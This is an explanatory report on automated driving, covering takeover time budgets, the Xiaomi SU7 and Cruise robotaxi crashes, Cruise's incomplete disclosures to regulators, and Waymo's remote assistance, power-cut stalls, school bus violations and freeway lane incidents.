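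An early request to take over can also seem like a false alarm if the driver looks up and sees nothing unusual. Liang and colleagues therefore expect the outcome to improve with more warning time up to a point, and then gradually get worse. They present this as a hypothesis, and nobody has yet measured the shape of the curve.

They propose calculating the budget for each occasion:

*time budget = predicted takeover time + buffer*

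The buffer is the time the driver has left after the first deliberate input. It covers the braking or lane change, plus a margin for errors in the prediction. In the examples reviewed, takeover took 2.65 seconds on average, and the recommended time budgets left another 6 seconds.

Liang tested the idea in her thesis with 57 drivers aged 18 to 72. In a simulator at Delft, they took over from automated driving and changed lanes to avoid a collision, with seven seconds to do so each time. She set the traffic at 0, 10 or 20 vehicles per kilometre and combined each density with a memory task at three levels of difficulty. After every takeover, the drivers said how much more or less time they would have liked.

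Nobody crashed, but most wanted more than seven seconds. Their preferences fitted a straight line:

*preferred budget = 0.86 × takeover time + 6.14 seconds*

A driver who needed 2 seconds to take over would prefer a budget of about 7.9 seconds, and one who needed 6 seconds would prefer 11.3. A 10-second budget would satisfy drivers who take over within about 4.5 seconds. The equation describes how much time drivers typically prefer for comfort, not how much they need for safety, and preferences varied a lot around it.

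Takeovers were safest and most comfortable when the buffer was 5 to 6 seconds. Every driver had the same seven seconds, so a buffer of that length means the driver took over in 1 to 2 seconds. Drivers who took over quickly may also have been better drivers or faced easier situations, so the experiment does not show that slower drivers would drive as well if given a longer buffer. Testing that would require randomly assigning different time budgets.

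The other requirement is to predict takeover time accurately before the request. Liang's best model was wrong by about 0.9 seconds on average. One of its most useful inputs was drivers' own assessment of their spare capacity, which a car could not easily obtain in advance. A camera that detects a book in the driver's hands would be a more practical start.

### Secondary tasks and staged requests

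What the driver is doing affects the takeover, but sometimes less than traffic does. In one experiment from Liang and colleagues' review, a phone conversation raised young drivers' average takeover time in light traffic from 2.58 to 2.76 seconds, while heavy traffic without the conversation raised it to 3.52 seconds. Liang's 2026 experiment had a similar pattern. Denser traffic made drivers brake and steer harder, while the memory task had no clear effect on braking or steering, though it made drivers feel less safe and brought them closer to a collision.

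These tasks occupied the mind but left the hands free. Reading a magazine, as drivers did in Eriksson and Stanton's study, also occupied the hands and eyes, and UDV found the same kind of delay with handheld devices. Restricting drivers to activities on the car's own screen is therefore a sensible rule, although a film on that screen can still absorb their attention.

A staged request is meant to give the driver more time to prepare without demanding a sudden response. The first signal warns the driver that a takeover is coming, and the second is the instruction to act. Liang compares the first stage to the comfortable part of her buffer, when the driver can look around without having to act. More notice is not always better here either. In a 2025 experiment she cites, drivers preferred an interval of 7 seconds and paid more attention to their other task when it was 9 seconds.

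### How far to trust simulators

Most of this evidence comes from simulators, because researchers can't put an inattentive volunteer two seconds from a real concrete barrier. *Transition to Manual* (Eriksson, Banks and Stanton, 2017) compared the 26 simulator drivers with 12 people who drove a Tesla Model S on the M40 and M42 motorways in England. In the Tesla, an iPad beside the instruments displayed the same requests as in the simulator, and a safety driver sat in the passenger seat.

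| | Simulator | Motorway |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest takeover | 1.97 s | 1.21 s |
| Median | 4.56 s | 3.08 s |
| Slowest takeover | 25.75 s | 15.41 s |

Drivers took back control about 1.5 seconds faster on the real road than in the simulator, so simulator times are not suitable for direct use in a design. The two distributions had a similar shape, including the long tail. Eriksson and colleagues concluded that simulators have relative validity, meaning they show which conditions make people slower, but not absolute validity.

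Their main statistical evidence for this is weaker than it appears. They reported a correlation of 0.97 between simulator and road times, but only after sorting both sets from shortest to longest, and two sorted lists nearly always correlate strongly. The correlation confirms that the distributions have similar shapes, but it cannot show that simulators rank drivers or situations correctly.

The faster times on the motorway do not justify shortening Level 3 time budgets, because the Tesla was a Level 2 car whose drivers had to supervise it. These drivers also had extra driver training and some experience with assistance systems, and none of them was reading a magazine. They could take over with the pedals, the wheel or a stalk, whereas the simulator drivers had to find a button on a touchscreen.

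It is even less certain how well simulators represent driving after a takeover. In *Automation Aftereffects*, Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues note that simulator studies have found delayed responses and more aggressive avoidance manoeuvres, apparently worse after longer periods of automation. They said it was unknown how far this applies to real driving, and studied it with 17 participants in a roadworks zone on a test track.

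### The Xiaomi SU7 crash: a warning two seconds before impact

On the night of 29 March 2025, a Xiaomi SU7 hit a concrete barrier at roadworks on an expressway in Anhui, China, and its three occupants died. The car was using a Level 2 system, so the driver was supposed to be supervising. Three days later Xiaomi published a summary of the car's log:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 22:27:17 | The driver switches on assisted driving |
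| 22:28:17 | The car warns of mild distraction |
| 22:36:48 | The car warns that the driver's hands are off the wheel |
| 22:44:24 | The car warns of an obstacle ahead and begins to slow from 116 km/h |
| 22:44:25 | The driver takes over, steers left and presses the brake pedal 31% of the way |
| 22:44:26 to 22:44:28 | The car hits the barrier |

The last speed Xiaomi could confirm was about 97 km/h. Reports usually give the time between warning and impact as two seconds, the shortest interval consistent with the log.

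A car travelling at 116 km/h covers 32.2 metres every second. Braking hard at 7 m/s², it needs 74 metres to stop, not counting the driver's reaction time.

| Time between warning and obstacle | Distance at 116 km/h | Result if the driver brakes hard after 1 second |
|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 64 m | Hits the obstacle at about 87 km/h |
| 10 seconds | 322 m | Stops with about 216 m to spare |

A driver given two seconds of warning would have hit the barrier at about 42 km/h, even if they had braked fully as soon as the alert came. A driver given ten seconds could have waited 7.7 seconds before braking hard and still stopped in time.

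If the interval was closer to four seconds, the distance would have been about 129 metres, and full braking after one second could just have prevented the crash. The high final speed suggests that the interval was near the short end, but the times are rounded to the second, so this is uncertain. Either way, the driver reacted within about a second, faster than the average in almost every takeover experiment, so it is hard to blame the crash on a slow response to the last warning.

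Under the rules of Level 2, the driver was responsible for spotting the roadworks, and the car had issued two earlier warnings about attention. But the car was travelling at 116 km/h at night and recognised the closed lane only two seconds before reaching it, so it relied entirely on the driver to notice it first. Tesla drivers have had the same difficulty with late warnings in fog and glare. Xiaomi also said that the car's emergency braking did not respond to obstacles such as traffic cones and water-filled barriers.

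The car needed a driver to supervise it, so the crash is not evidence that Level 3 hand-overs fail. A Level 3 system approaching the same roadworks would have had to recognise them early enough to brake by itself.

### China's new rules

The Chinese government's first response was to restrict how companies describe and release Level 2 systems. In April 2025 the industry ministry called in the carmakers and told them to stop exaggerating what their software could do, advertising driver assistance as autonomous driving, and using customers to test unfinished features. It also tightened control over software updates sent to cars already on the road.

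In September 2025 the ministry proposed a compulsory safety standard for Level 2 cars that would apply from 2027. The draft required cars to check that drivers had their hands on the wheel and were looking at the road. Tesla's August 2026 recall in China similarly added camera monitoring of drivers.

Better monitoring would make a driver more likely to see the roadworks early, but it would not help the software detect them sooner, so it has to be combined with tests of what the car can detect. The restrictions on advertising are harder to evaluate. They may correct some false beliefs, but experienced drivers also become complacent about systems whose limits they understand.

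China has been more permissive with Level 3, though under close control. In December 2025 it approved two models for limited use, one in traffic jams at up to 50 km/h and the other on designated roads at up to 80 km/h. Authorities have also licensed road tests of Level 3 cars at up to 120 km/h. At that speed a car travels 333 metres in the ten seconds allowed for a takeover, and braking to a stop at 4 m/s² would take another 139 metres.

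### Why European and American makers stepped back

While China was licensing tests, three large carmakers retreated from Level 3. In 2026 Mercedes left Drive Pilot out of its revised S-Class because demand was low and the system was expensive to build, and focused instead on a Level 2 system that also works in cities. BMW dropped its Level 3 option, which worked in traffic jams at up to 60 km/h, from the revised 7 Series for the same reasons. Stellantis, the owner of Peugeot and Jeep, developed a system with the same speed limit but shelved it before it went on sale. It said that demand was limited, and it also faced high costs and technical difficulties.

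Level 3 cars have a commercial problem. They need backup brakes and steering, extra sensors and a lengthy approval process, and their makers accept more responsibility for crashes. Yet early systems worked mainly in motorway traffic jams and good weather. A Level 2 system costs less and can steer on far more roads, although the driver has to keep watching.

There is also a safety argument for skipping Level 3 and waiting for Level 4. People are least reliable at paying attention just after a long period when they haven't needed to, and no time budget suits everybody. Eriksson's thesis cites several researchers who consider intermediate automation hazardous for this reason. A Level 3 car must already be able to stop without its driver. If engineers can make that stop safe enough in all the car's operating conditions, they have done much of the work for Level 4 and could let the driver sleep.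 Otherwise, the car depends on a driver who may need 15 seconds to understand what is happening on the road.

The argument against Level 3 is strongest when the alternative is a working Level 4 car or an attentive driver. It is weaker when the alternative is a more capable Level 2 system, which is what carmakers have mostly replaced Level 3 with in practice. A Level 2 driver gets no guaranteed warning and may have two seconds to take over, as in the Anhui crash. Under Regulation 157, a Level 3 driver normally gets at least ten seconds, and the car must brake for stopped vehicles and can bring itself to a halt. Drivers are equally prone to look away in both kinds of car, but only Level 3 is designed to allow for it.

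Too few people have driven Level 3 cars for crash statistics to confirm that advantage, and most of their driving was at low speed. Drive Pilot's record in traffic jams would be little evidence of its safety at 130 km/h, where stopping in a lane of moving traffic is much more dangerous. Still, the makers gave reasons related to costs, customers and engineering, and did not cite a record of drivers failing to take over.

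## Cruise in San Francisco, 2023: a driverless car that misread its own collision

A Level 4 car has no driver to hand over to, so its minimal risk manoeuvre has to be safe on its own. On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a hit-and-run driver knocked a pedestrian into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked, ran over her and stopped. As its minimal risk manoeuvre, it then tried to pull out of traffic, dragging her about 20 feet. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) reports that she was severely injured but survived.

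Most of the evidence comes from Cruise. Cruise (2024) published an investigation it had commissioned from the law firm Quinn Emanuel, with a technical appendix by the engineering firm Exponent. Cruise blacked out large parts of the appendix, and Quinn Emanuel did not interview any regulators. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, merged the timelines and drew the safety lessons that both firms had left out of scope.

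### From the green light to the final stop

The taxi and a Nissan were waiting side by side at a red light, with the taxi in the right-hand lane. After the light turned green, a woman stepped onto the crosswalk on the far side of the junction, against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She crossed the taxi's lane but had to stop in the Nissan's because oncoming traffic blocked her way.

| Seconds from the taxi's impact | Taxi's speed (mph) | Event |
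|---|---|---|
| −7.9 | 5.5 | She steps onto the crosswalk |
| −5.3 | 13.5 | She leaves the taxi's lane |
| −4.7 | 15 | She stops in the Nissan's lane |
| −2.9 | 17.6 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph without braking |
| −0.78 | 18.4 | She lands in the taxi's lane, 21.5 feet ahead |
| −0.25 | 19.1 | The taxi's software commands braking and steering |
| 0 | 18.6 | The taxi's front bumper hits her |
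| 1.78 | 0 | The taxi stops |
| 1.83 | 0 | The taxi starts to pull over, reaching 7.7 mph |
| 5.8 | Not given | The software registers a wheel problem and begins another stop |
| 8.8 | 0 | The taxi stops for good |

The software had tracked her as a pedestrian for 35 seconds before the Nissan hit her. It was also tracking the Nissan, and 4.8 seconds before the taxi hit her, the paths it predicted for her and the Nissan were consistent with a collision. But the software checked only whether either path would conflict with the taxi's own, so it did not respond.

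The Nissan carried her on its bonnet and roof for about 1.7 seconds. During that time the taxi's software began to lose track of her, and it last labelled her correctly 0.3 seconds before impact. When the taxi finally braked, it was responding to "occupied space" ahead that it could not identify.

According to Exponent, the taxi could have avoided her only if it had started braking as soon as she landed in its lane, 0.78 seconds before impact. It started about half a second later. Exponent estimated that a human driver would have taken 1.1 to 1.6 seconds to react, so the taxi reacted faster than most people would have, but it still hit her at almost full speed.

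Exponent also concluded that the collision might have been unavoidable even if the software had reacted when the Nissan hit her. This is hard to reconcile with Exponent's own calculation, because the Nissan hit her more than two seconds before the last moment when the car could have braked in time. A car that slowed down whenever someone was hit in the next lane would probably have avoided the collision.

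Koopman also criticises the taxi's earlier behaviour. It more than doubled its speed while the pedestrian was crossing its lane, because a learned model predicted that she would be clear by the time it arrived. The prediction was correct, but the extra speed left less time to react to anything unexpected. Koopman thinks the taxi may also have broken California's rule on slowing for pedestrians in crosswalks.

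### How a frontal impact became a side impact

After detecting a collision, Cruise's software estimated which side of the car had been hit and how hard, then chose a response. It located the impact using the positions of objects it had been tracking just before the collision.

The woman was lying so low and so close to the taxi that the car's body hid most of her from the lidar. Only one raised leg, bent outwards towards the next lane, was in view. The software therefore placed her beside the taxi and recorded a side impact. A frontal impact would have triggered an emergency stop, but the software rated the side impact as less severe and chose an "outermost lane stop", which meant pulling over to the edge of the road.

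The taxi was already in the outermost lane, so it should not have needed to move. However, its map mislabelled the edge of the lane, and the software did not accept the position as a valid stopping place. The taxi set off again a twentieth of a second after stopping. If either the software's estimate of the impact location or the map had been correct, the taxi would probably have stayed still.

The car's failure to recognise her as a pedestrian made no difference at this stage, because the collision software treated anything that was not a vehicle as a possible person. Exponent identified the software's mistaken detection of a side impact as the root cause. But the rule that let the car drive on after a side impact was also unsafe, because a person struck by the side of a car can fall under its wheels.

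One of the taxi's side cameras showed her feet and lower legs throughout. The software briefly detected the legs but did not classify or track them. It stopped the taxi only because her body resisted the taxi's motion, making one wheel turn by a different amount from the others. Luu writes in notes on the Quinn Emanuel report that the software interpreted this as a failed wheel speed sensor. Without that second misdiagnosis, the taxi could have dragged her for up to 100 feet.

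Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed to the crash, so this was another case of a system failing without an identified fault. The safeguard, a minimal risk manoeuvre, is safe only if the car is right about where it is, what it has hit and who is nearby. But Cruise's software chose the manoeuvre using the same perception system that had just lost track of the pedestrian.

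Exponent wrote that an attentive driver would have noticed an impact and would have investigated before driving on. The taxi had nobody inside, and it came to its final stop 8.8 seconds after the impact. A Level 3 driver normally has ten seconds to respond to a takeover request.

### Stopping at once or clearing the lane

Pulling over is often sensible, because a car that stops in its lane can be hit from behind or block an ambulance. Cruise had already drawn heavy criticism for taxis that became stranded in San Francisco traffic, and Koopman suggests this may have encouraged the company to get its cars out of the way quickly.

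The danger of leaving a stopped car in the lane depends heavily on the speed of approaching traffic. A driver at 25 mph, the speed limit at the crash site, needs about 26 metres to react and brake to a stop, but more than four times that distance at 70 mph. Moving the car is safer only if the risk to someone under or against it is lower than the risk of leaving it in the lane.

| Situation | Safer default |
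|---|---|
| A sensor fails on a motorway and the car has hit nothing | Clear the lane, if the remaining sensors can guide it |
| Two cars touch lightly and everyone nearby is accounted for | Clear the lane |
| The car hits a person or an unidentified object | Stay still |
| A pedestrian disappears from tracking close to the car | Stay still until someone has located them |

A person struck on a fast road is the hardest case, because staying put and moving could both be fatal. Even then, the car should follow Koopman's rule and not move until the position of every vulnerable road user, including anyone who might be under it, is unambiguous. He also recommends waiting briefly for remote staff after a collision. In San Francisco they connected within about five seconds, so waiting would have delayed traffic very little.

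### The software remedy

The day after the crash, Cruise's engineers and safety staff asked whether to ground the fleet until they could improve the detection of people close to or under its cars. The chief executive, Kyle Vogt, and the chief operating officer decided the data did not justify grounding it. Vogt reportedly called the crash an "edge case". The driverless fleet kept running outside California until 26 October, two days after the state suspended Cruise's permits.

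Cruise recalled the software on 950 cars on 2 November (*Equipment Recall Report*, 2023). According to the report, after a collision with a pedestrian low on the ground in front of it, a car could pull over when it should stay still. Cruise changed the collision detection software and said that a taxi with the update would have stayed still on 2 October.

That test covers one crash. Cruise could have passed it by correcting the confusion between front and side impacts for a person lying in that position, or by keeping the car still after any contact with a possible person. The second change would also protect people in many other positions. The recall report does not specify which change Cruise made, and it gives no results for other kinds of collision, such as one with a cyclist who falls under the side of the car.

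Either change would affect only what happens after an impact. The recall did not cover the mislabelled map, the loss of tracking or the failure to respond to a crash in the next lane. NHTSA was also investigating whether Cruise's cars were cautious enough around pedestrians, after two crashes and two public reports of cars encroaching on people in crosswalks.

Cruise estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could recur once in every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven a little over five million miles when the first one happened. If the true rate were one in 100 million, the chance of one happening that early would have been about 5%, compared with about 40% at one in 10 million. One crash is weak evidence, but it favours the higher rate. Cruise's range implies between 2 and 20 such collisions over 200 million miles, roughly the distance Waymo's taxis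 have now driven.

### What the remote staff saw

Cruise's remote assistance staff in Arizona could advise its cars but did not watch each one continuously. The taxi sent them a three-second video of the collision and connected them while it was already pulling over. In notes from Cruise's internal review, one operator recalled seeing the pedestrian "flung onto hood" and being able to "see and hear the bumps". Quinn Emanuel could not interview the operators to check this.

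The staff later spoke to rescuers through the car and were told to keep it still. They had no chance to prevent the dragging, because the software moved the car without waiting for them. A bystander called the emergency services, and Koopman found no sign that anyone working for Cruise did.

Waiting for remote staff helps only if they understand what they see. Cruise's incident team initially graded the crash as minor, apparently because remote assistance had described it as a "minor collision". At the scene, a contractor photographed blood and skin two to three car lengths behind the taxi's final position, but Quinn Emanuel found no conclusive evidence that any Cruise employee knew of the dragging that night. At 3:45 a.m. an engineering director worked out from the remote assistance data that the taxi had moved again, and told colleagues in a company chat channel. More than 100 employees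 knew by the morning.

### What Cruise told regulators and reporters

Cruise's leaders had spent the night trying to correct news stories that blamed the taxi for the original collision. On 3 October they planned to show regulators a 45-second video that included the dragging and let it "speak for itself", without mentioning the dragging unless someone asked. The employee sharing the video had a poor internet connection at home.

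| Audience | Account on 3 October | Fuller account |
|---|---|---|
| City transport, police and fire officials | Full video without interruption; they noticed the second movement and asked about it | Same day |
| NHTSA | Interrupted video; the written report omitted the dragging | Video that afternoon, written account in early November |
| California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) | Video, but the two sides dispute which part it showed | Full video on 13 October |
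| California Public Utilities Commission | Phone call that did not mention the dragging | Full video on 19 October |
| Reporters | Video that left out the dragging, and a statement that the taxi stopped immediately | Blog post on 24 October |

In a sworn declaration filed with the California Public Utilities Commission (2023), the commission's analyst said Cruise had told her that the taxi stopped immediately and contacted remote assistance. She also denied that Cruise had offered her the video, but Cruise's employee remembered offering it.

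NHTSA asked for "post-crash details" on its form, but Cruise left the dragging out of its first two written reports. In the second, it wrote that there were no updates. Cruise had delegated much of the work to a paralegal, who said he had not known about the dragging when he filed the first report. However, a senior lawyer who did know was among those asked to approve that report.

Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but did not find that Cruise had intended to mislead them. Its report also includes second-hand accounts that an employee was relieved the DMV had not noticed the dragging. Cruise later admitted, in a November 2024 agreement with federal prosecutors, that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation, and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine.

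### Suspension, penalties and the end of the service

California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023) halted Cruise's commercial driverless operations on 24 October on the grounds that the cars were not safe for public operation and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) confirmed that the company could still test with a safety driver. KQED reported that the utilities commission also suspended Cruise's permit to carry passengers.

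Koopman argues that poor disclosure, more than the crash, was the main reason Cruise had to shut down operations. Poor disclosure certainly lost Cruise the regulators' trust. But the DMV's first ground for suspending the company's permits concerned the taxi's behaviour, so Cruise might have lost them even if it had given a full account on 3 October.

The state's financial penalty was small. Cruise agreed to pay the utilities commission $112,500, or $7,500 for each of the 15 days it had withheld information, according to Claims Journal (2024). SFist (2024) reported that the commission had declined to investigate independently and relied on the investigation Cruise had paid for. Cruise also paid the pedestrian an $8 million settlement. In September 2024 it agreed to pay NHTSA a further $1.5 million penalty over its incomplete crash reports.

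The business consequences were much larger. Vogt resigned, and Cruise dismissed nine executives and cut 24% of its staff, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). General Motors stopped funding the taxi business in December 2024, citing growing competition and the time and money needed to expand the business. By then Cruise had not offered driverless rides for more than 13 months.

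## Waymo: driverless taxis, remote helpers and people in the street

Cruise's closure left Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, as the leading American operator of driverless taxis. By February 2026 its 3,000 cars were providing more than 400,000 rides a week, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). Nobody on board drives, but the service still depends on people. Remote assistants answer requests from the cars, roadside crews collect stuck cars, and police officers and firefighters sometimes have to move one themselves. Pedestrians, schoolchildren and road workers have no part in the service but share the street with the cars.

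### What remote assistants can do

In February 2026 Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how their remote staff work. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, replied that its remote staff can only give advice, and that if a truck gets no answer, it will do something safe by itself, such as pulling off the freeway. Waymo's letter describes a similar arrangement.

Waymo's agents respond to requests from the cars rather than watching them continuously. A car sends a request when it meets an ambiguous situation, sometimes even when the software could proceed confidently. The request goes to an available agent with the right certification, who usually replies within seconds and is then free to take another. Waymo says the cars resolve the vast majority of requests themselves before an agent answers.

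| Kind of help | Example | What the car does |
|---|---|---|
| Answering a question | Whether a school bus has its signals on | Uses or rejects the answer |
| Suggesting a path | A way around an obstacle | Follows it only if the software judges it safe |
| Prompting a short movement | Getting a stopped car off a fast road and onto the shoulder | Creeps forward at 2 mph with the steering at a fixed angle |

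As of February, Waymo had used the last of these only in training. Tesla allows remote operators to do more. In its reply to Markey, the company said its cars accept direct input from a remote operator, but only from a standstill and with limits on speed and acceleration.

Zoox, Amazon's driverless taxi company, told Markey that its staff can see and hear what the car's sensors pick up, and can also see the car's planned next move. Seeing the plan lets staff judge whether it is sensible without having to come up with one themselves.

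While a Waymo car waits for an answer, its software remains in control. The car may keep driving, or stay where it is if the question is whether to go. If the connection fails, the car should find somewhere to pull over. The median one-way signal delay is 150 milliseconds between a car and an American centre, and 250 milliseconds for the centres in the Philippines. Such a delay would be a serious problem for someone steering remotely, but it hardly matters for a question that takes several seconds to answer.

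About 70 agents are on duty at any time, or one for every 43 cars, which is enough only if few cars need help at once.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's software treats a dark signal as a four-way stop, but it sometimes requests confirmation from an agent before the car goes. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day.

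The first few hours went fairly well. But from about 5 p.m., requests rose far above their usual level, according to Waymo's (2026) filing with California's utilities commission. Cars that were waiting for an answer stayed at the intersections. Fortune (2025) described some that stopped in the middle of an intersection, forcing other drivers to swerve around them. Waymo suspended the service at 5:55 p.m.

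Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area and logged 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. Ordinary congestion caused some of the stops, and more than 96% ended with the car driving on by itself. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) counts each stop as a separate car, which nearly doubles the number of cars involved.

Waymo has not published how many requests came in or how long each one took, so the numbers in this example are invented. If ten helpers each spend an average of 30 seconds on a request, together they can answer 20 a minute.

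| Requests per minute | Average wait before a helper is free |
|---|---|
| 12 | Less than 1 second |
| 18 | 20 seconds |
| 19 | 50 seconds |
| 25 | No stable average; 7.5 minutes after half an hour, and rising |

The first three waits come from the standard formula for a queue with random arrivals and varying handling times. They rise steeply as demand approaches capacity. At 25 requests a minute, the helpers fall behind by five requests every minute. After half an hour, 150 cars are waiting, and the helpers must deal with all of them before they reach a new request.

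A real jam can be worse than this, because a stopped car obstructs other cars. Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law, noted that some robotaxis were blocking other robotaxis. Someone then has to free certain cars before others, which is difficult if the company handles each car's request separately.

Doubling the number of helpers would double the capacity, but it would be expensive for such a rare event. Waymo has mainly tried to reduce demand instead. It can now mark an area as blacked out, so that cars there send fewer requests, and a sudden rise in requests about traffic lights without power triggers an internal alert. As with setting the threshold of a failure alarm, there is a trade-off. Fewer requests leave fewer cars stranded, but they also mean that a person checks fewer of the software's mistakes. The change is probably right, since a car stuck in a junction with no working lights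 is itself a hazard.

### Emergency crews and driverless cars

The power cut also overwhelmed the telephone line that Waymo keeps for police and fire services. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which the agency filed on behalf of several city departments, reports that dispatchers called the line 31 times, for a total of 2 hours and 36 minutes. One person was on the line for 53 minutes, mostly on hold.

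SFMTA describes three cases in which Waymo cars got in the way of the fire department. Firefighters going to the substation fire had to move one car so other crews could get through. Another car fully blocked a street on the route to a working fire. The third stopped an ambulance, which arrived 40 minutes late. The substation case happened at about 2:20 p.m., well before the surge in requests, so the queue cannot explain that case.

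Dealing with a driverless car takes a trained person away from the emergency at each step. Crews start with hand signals. If the car does not respond, they talk to the company through the car's external speaker and microphone, and remote staff try to reposition it. If that fails too, the company can release the controls so that a firefighter can drive the car away.

The city says its crews moved at least four cars that day, while Waymo knows of two. Waymo told KQED that its own roadside staff and tow trucks collected another 62. The city warns that its staff had more urgent work than keeping records, and that it cannot fully separate the harm done by stalled cars from the effects of the outage.

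California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced rules that address several of these problems. Companies must answer emergency crews within 30 seconds and give them access to a manual override. Local officials can also declare an area off limits, and a company then has two minutes to direct its cars to leave.

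The override may be the most useful of these in another blackout, because answering the phone does not move a car, and a car stuck in traffic cannot leave when instructed to. The rules also require much more spare capacity than Waymo had in December, because crews will call at the same time when an event strands hundreds of cars.

### School buses

Every American state requires drivers to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, because children may be crossing the road. Waymo's cars have broken this rule repeatedly in Austin and Atlanta, including after a software update that was supposed to fix the problem.

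| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 22 September 2025 | A Waymo car drives around a stopped bus in Atlanta |
| October 2025 | NHTSA opens an inquiry |
| 17 November 2025 | Waymo finishes updating its fleet |
| 20 November 2025 | Austin's school district reports 19 violations and asks Waymo not to operate while buses are loading and unloading |
| 1 December 2025 | Another car passes a bus in Austin |
| 10 December 2025 | Waymo files a recall report for the November update |
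| 12 January 2026 | A car in Austin passes a bus after a remote agent gives it a wrong answer |
| 25 March 2026 | Another car passes a bus in Austin |
| November 2026 | NHTSA opens an inquiry into whether the recall worked |

In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo describes cars that had stopped or were stopping for a bus, then drove on before the bus had switched off its signals.

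Austin's school police told Fox Business (*US investigating Waymo*, 2025) that in the December violation, children were boarding the bus and its lights had already been flashing for nearly a minute. Waymo said the update had made its cars better than human drivers at handling school buses, and that its cars had proceeded cautiously when nobody was present. But Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that a student was crossing the street in one of the earlier cases.

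Blad (2026) reported in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* that by late January the district had recorded 23 violations and Atlanta's schools had recorded nine.

The incident of 12 January is different because the car stopped and requested remote assistance. It was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. According to the NTSB, it sent a remote agent in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" While it waited, another car passed the bus. The agent replied "No", and the Waymo car drove past the extended stop arms. Six vehicles passed the bus in all, and nobody was hurt.

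Waymo and the other companies told Senator Markey that their cars reject dangerous advice, but his office argues that this incident casts doubt on that claim. A car can reject a suggested path if it detects a cyclist in the way, because it has its own evidence that the advice is bad. But when a car asks about a bus's signals, its own evidence is uncertain, so it has little basis for overruling the agent, who is then the last check. The agent in this incident was in the United States, which suggests that moving these jobs there from the Philippines, as some critics want, would not by itself prevent such mistakes.

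NHTSA opened a new inquiry covering 2,895 vehicles because most of the incidents it identified happened after the recall fix, according to its *Effectiveness of recall remedy for Waymo AVs passing stopped school buses*. Waymo says it has received no citations since March 2026. That is encouraging, but the period includes the summer holidays, and a citation depends on a bus camera or a police officer catching the violation.

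### Why a patch cannot guarantee the rule

A car must wait until the school bus's lights stop flashing and its arm folds in. For a learned driver to follow this rule every time, its perception model has to recognise the bus and its signals from any angle, in glare or when a van partly hides the bus, without treating the dark half of a flash as the end of the signal. The software then has to keep waiting while other cars go past, although moving traffic is usually good evidence that the way is clear.

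Waiting also has to take priority over the car's other aims. The recall report mentions features Waymo designed to avoid holding up priority vehicles, and this aim could conflict with staying stopped beside a bus.

Engineers could write the rule as ordinary code that overrides the learned planner. Waymo's cars already have a separate layer that checks the planned path. But the override would work only when the perception model detected that the signals were on, and in January the car could not determine whether they were.

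To fix recorded failures, engineers typically add similar scenes to the training data, retrain the model and check that it now handles them. They cannot collect every combination of bus, street, weather and traffic, and retraining can slightly change how the model behaves in scenes it used to handle well. Signals from people are even harder to handle because gestures such as a crossing guard's raised hand or an officer waving traffic through a red light have no standard form and can contradict the ordinary rules of the road.

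Showing that a rare failure has been fixed also takes a lot of driving. Waymo says its cars meet thousands of school buses a week. If the number is 5,000 and the software handles 99.9% of them correctly, the cars would still pass five buses illegally every week. To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate was below 1 in 10,000, the fleet would need about 30,000 encounters in a row without a violation, which would take six weeks. The result might not hold for a new software version.

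Human drivers pass school buses too, as five of them did in Austin that morning. But one driver's bad habit affects only the streets they drive on, while a flaw in Waymo's software is present in the whole fleet until the company finds and corrects it.

In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman asks when a company should stop operating instead of carrying on while it works on a patch. Austin's school district asked Waymo to stop only during the hours when school buses were running. Waymo refused, according to the district's account in CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025). Koopman notes that the company could also have put safety drivers in the cars.

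Keeping the cars away from buses would have protected the children without depending on the software to recognise anything. The best argument against doing so is that some passengers would have travelled instead with human drivers, who may well crash more often. That might justify refusing to close the whole service, but it is a weak reason not to pause for a few hours a day where Waymo knew its cars were breaking the law.

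### Closed freeway lanes

California's regulator has since imposed a restriction of this kind over a different problem. Waymo began offering freeway rides in late 2025. *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall* (Curry, 2026) reports 13 incidents involving construction zones in Phoenix and the San Francisco Bay Area in April and May 2026. On 18 May alone, seven cars drove between the cones into closed lanes. Waymo paused its freeway service and in June recalled all 3,871 of its vehicles.

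Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026) quotes the recall filing, which gives two possible causes. The cars were either failing to recognise the construction zone or "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards". The first is a perception error and the second a planning error, so a patch that improved cone detection would not help a car that had detected the cones and driven through to avoid something else.

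Waymo updated the software and began returning to freeways in late July. On 5 November, three of its cars entered an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, a car on Interstate 280 tried to pass highway patrol vehicles holding traffic back so debris could be cleared. Officers had to block it with their cruisers.

On 11 November the California DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from all the state's freeways. A DMV spokesperson told Kelety (2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*) that the cars posed "an imminent hazard to public safety" because they kept entering construction zones where people were working. Waymo said the encounters on Route 101 had caused no injuries or collisions. It also suspended freeway rides in its other markets.

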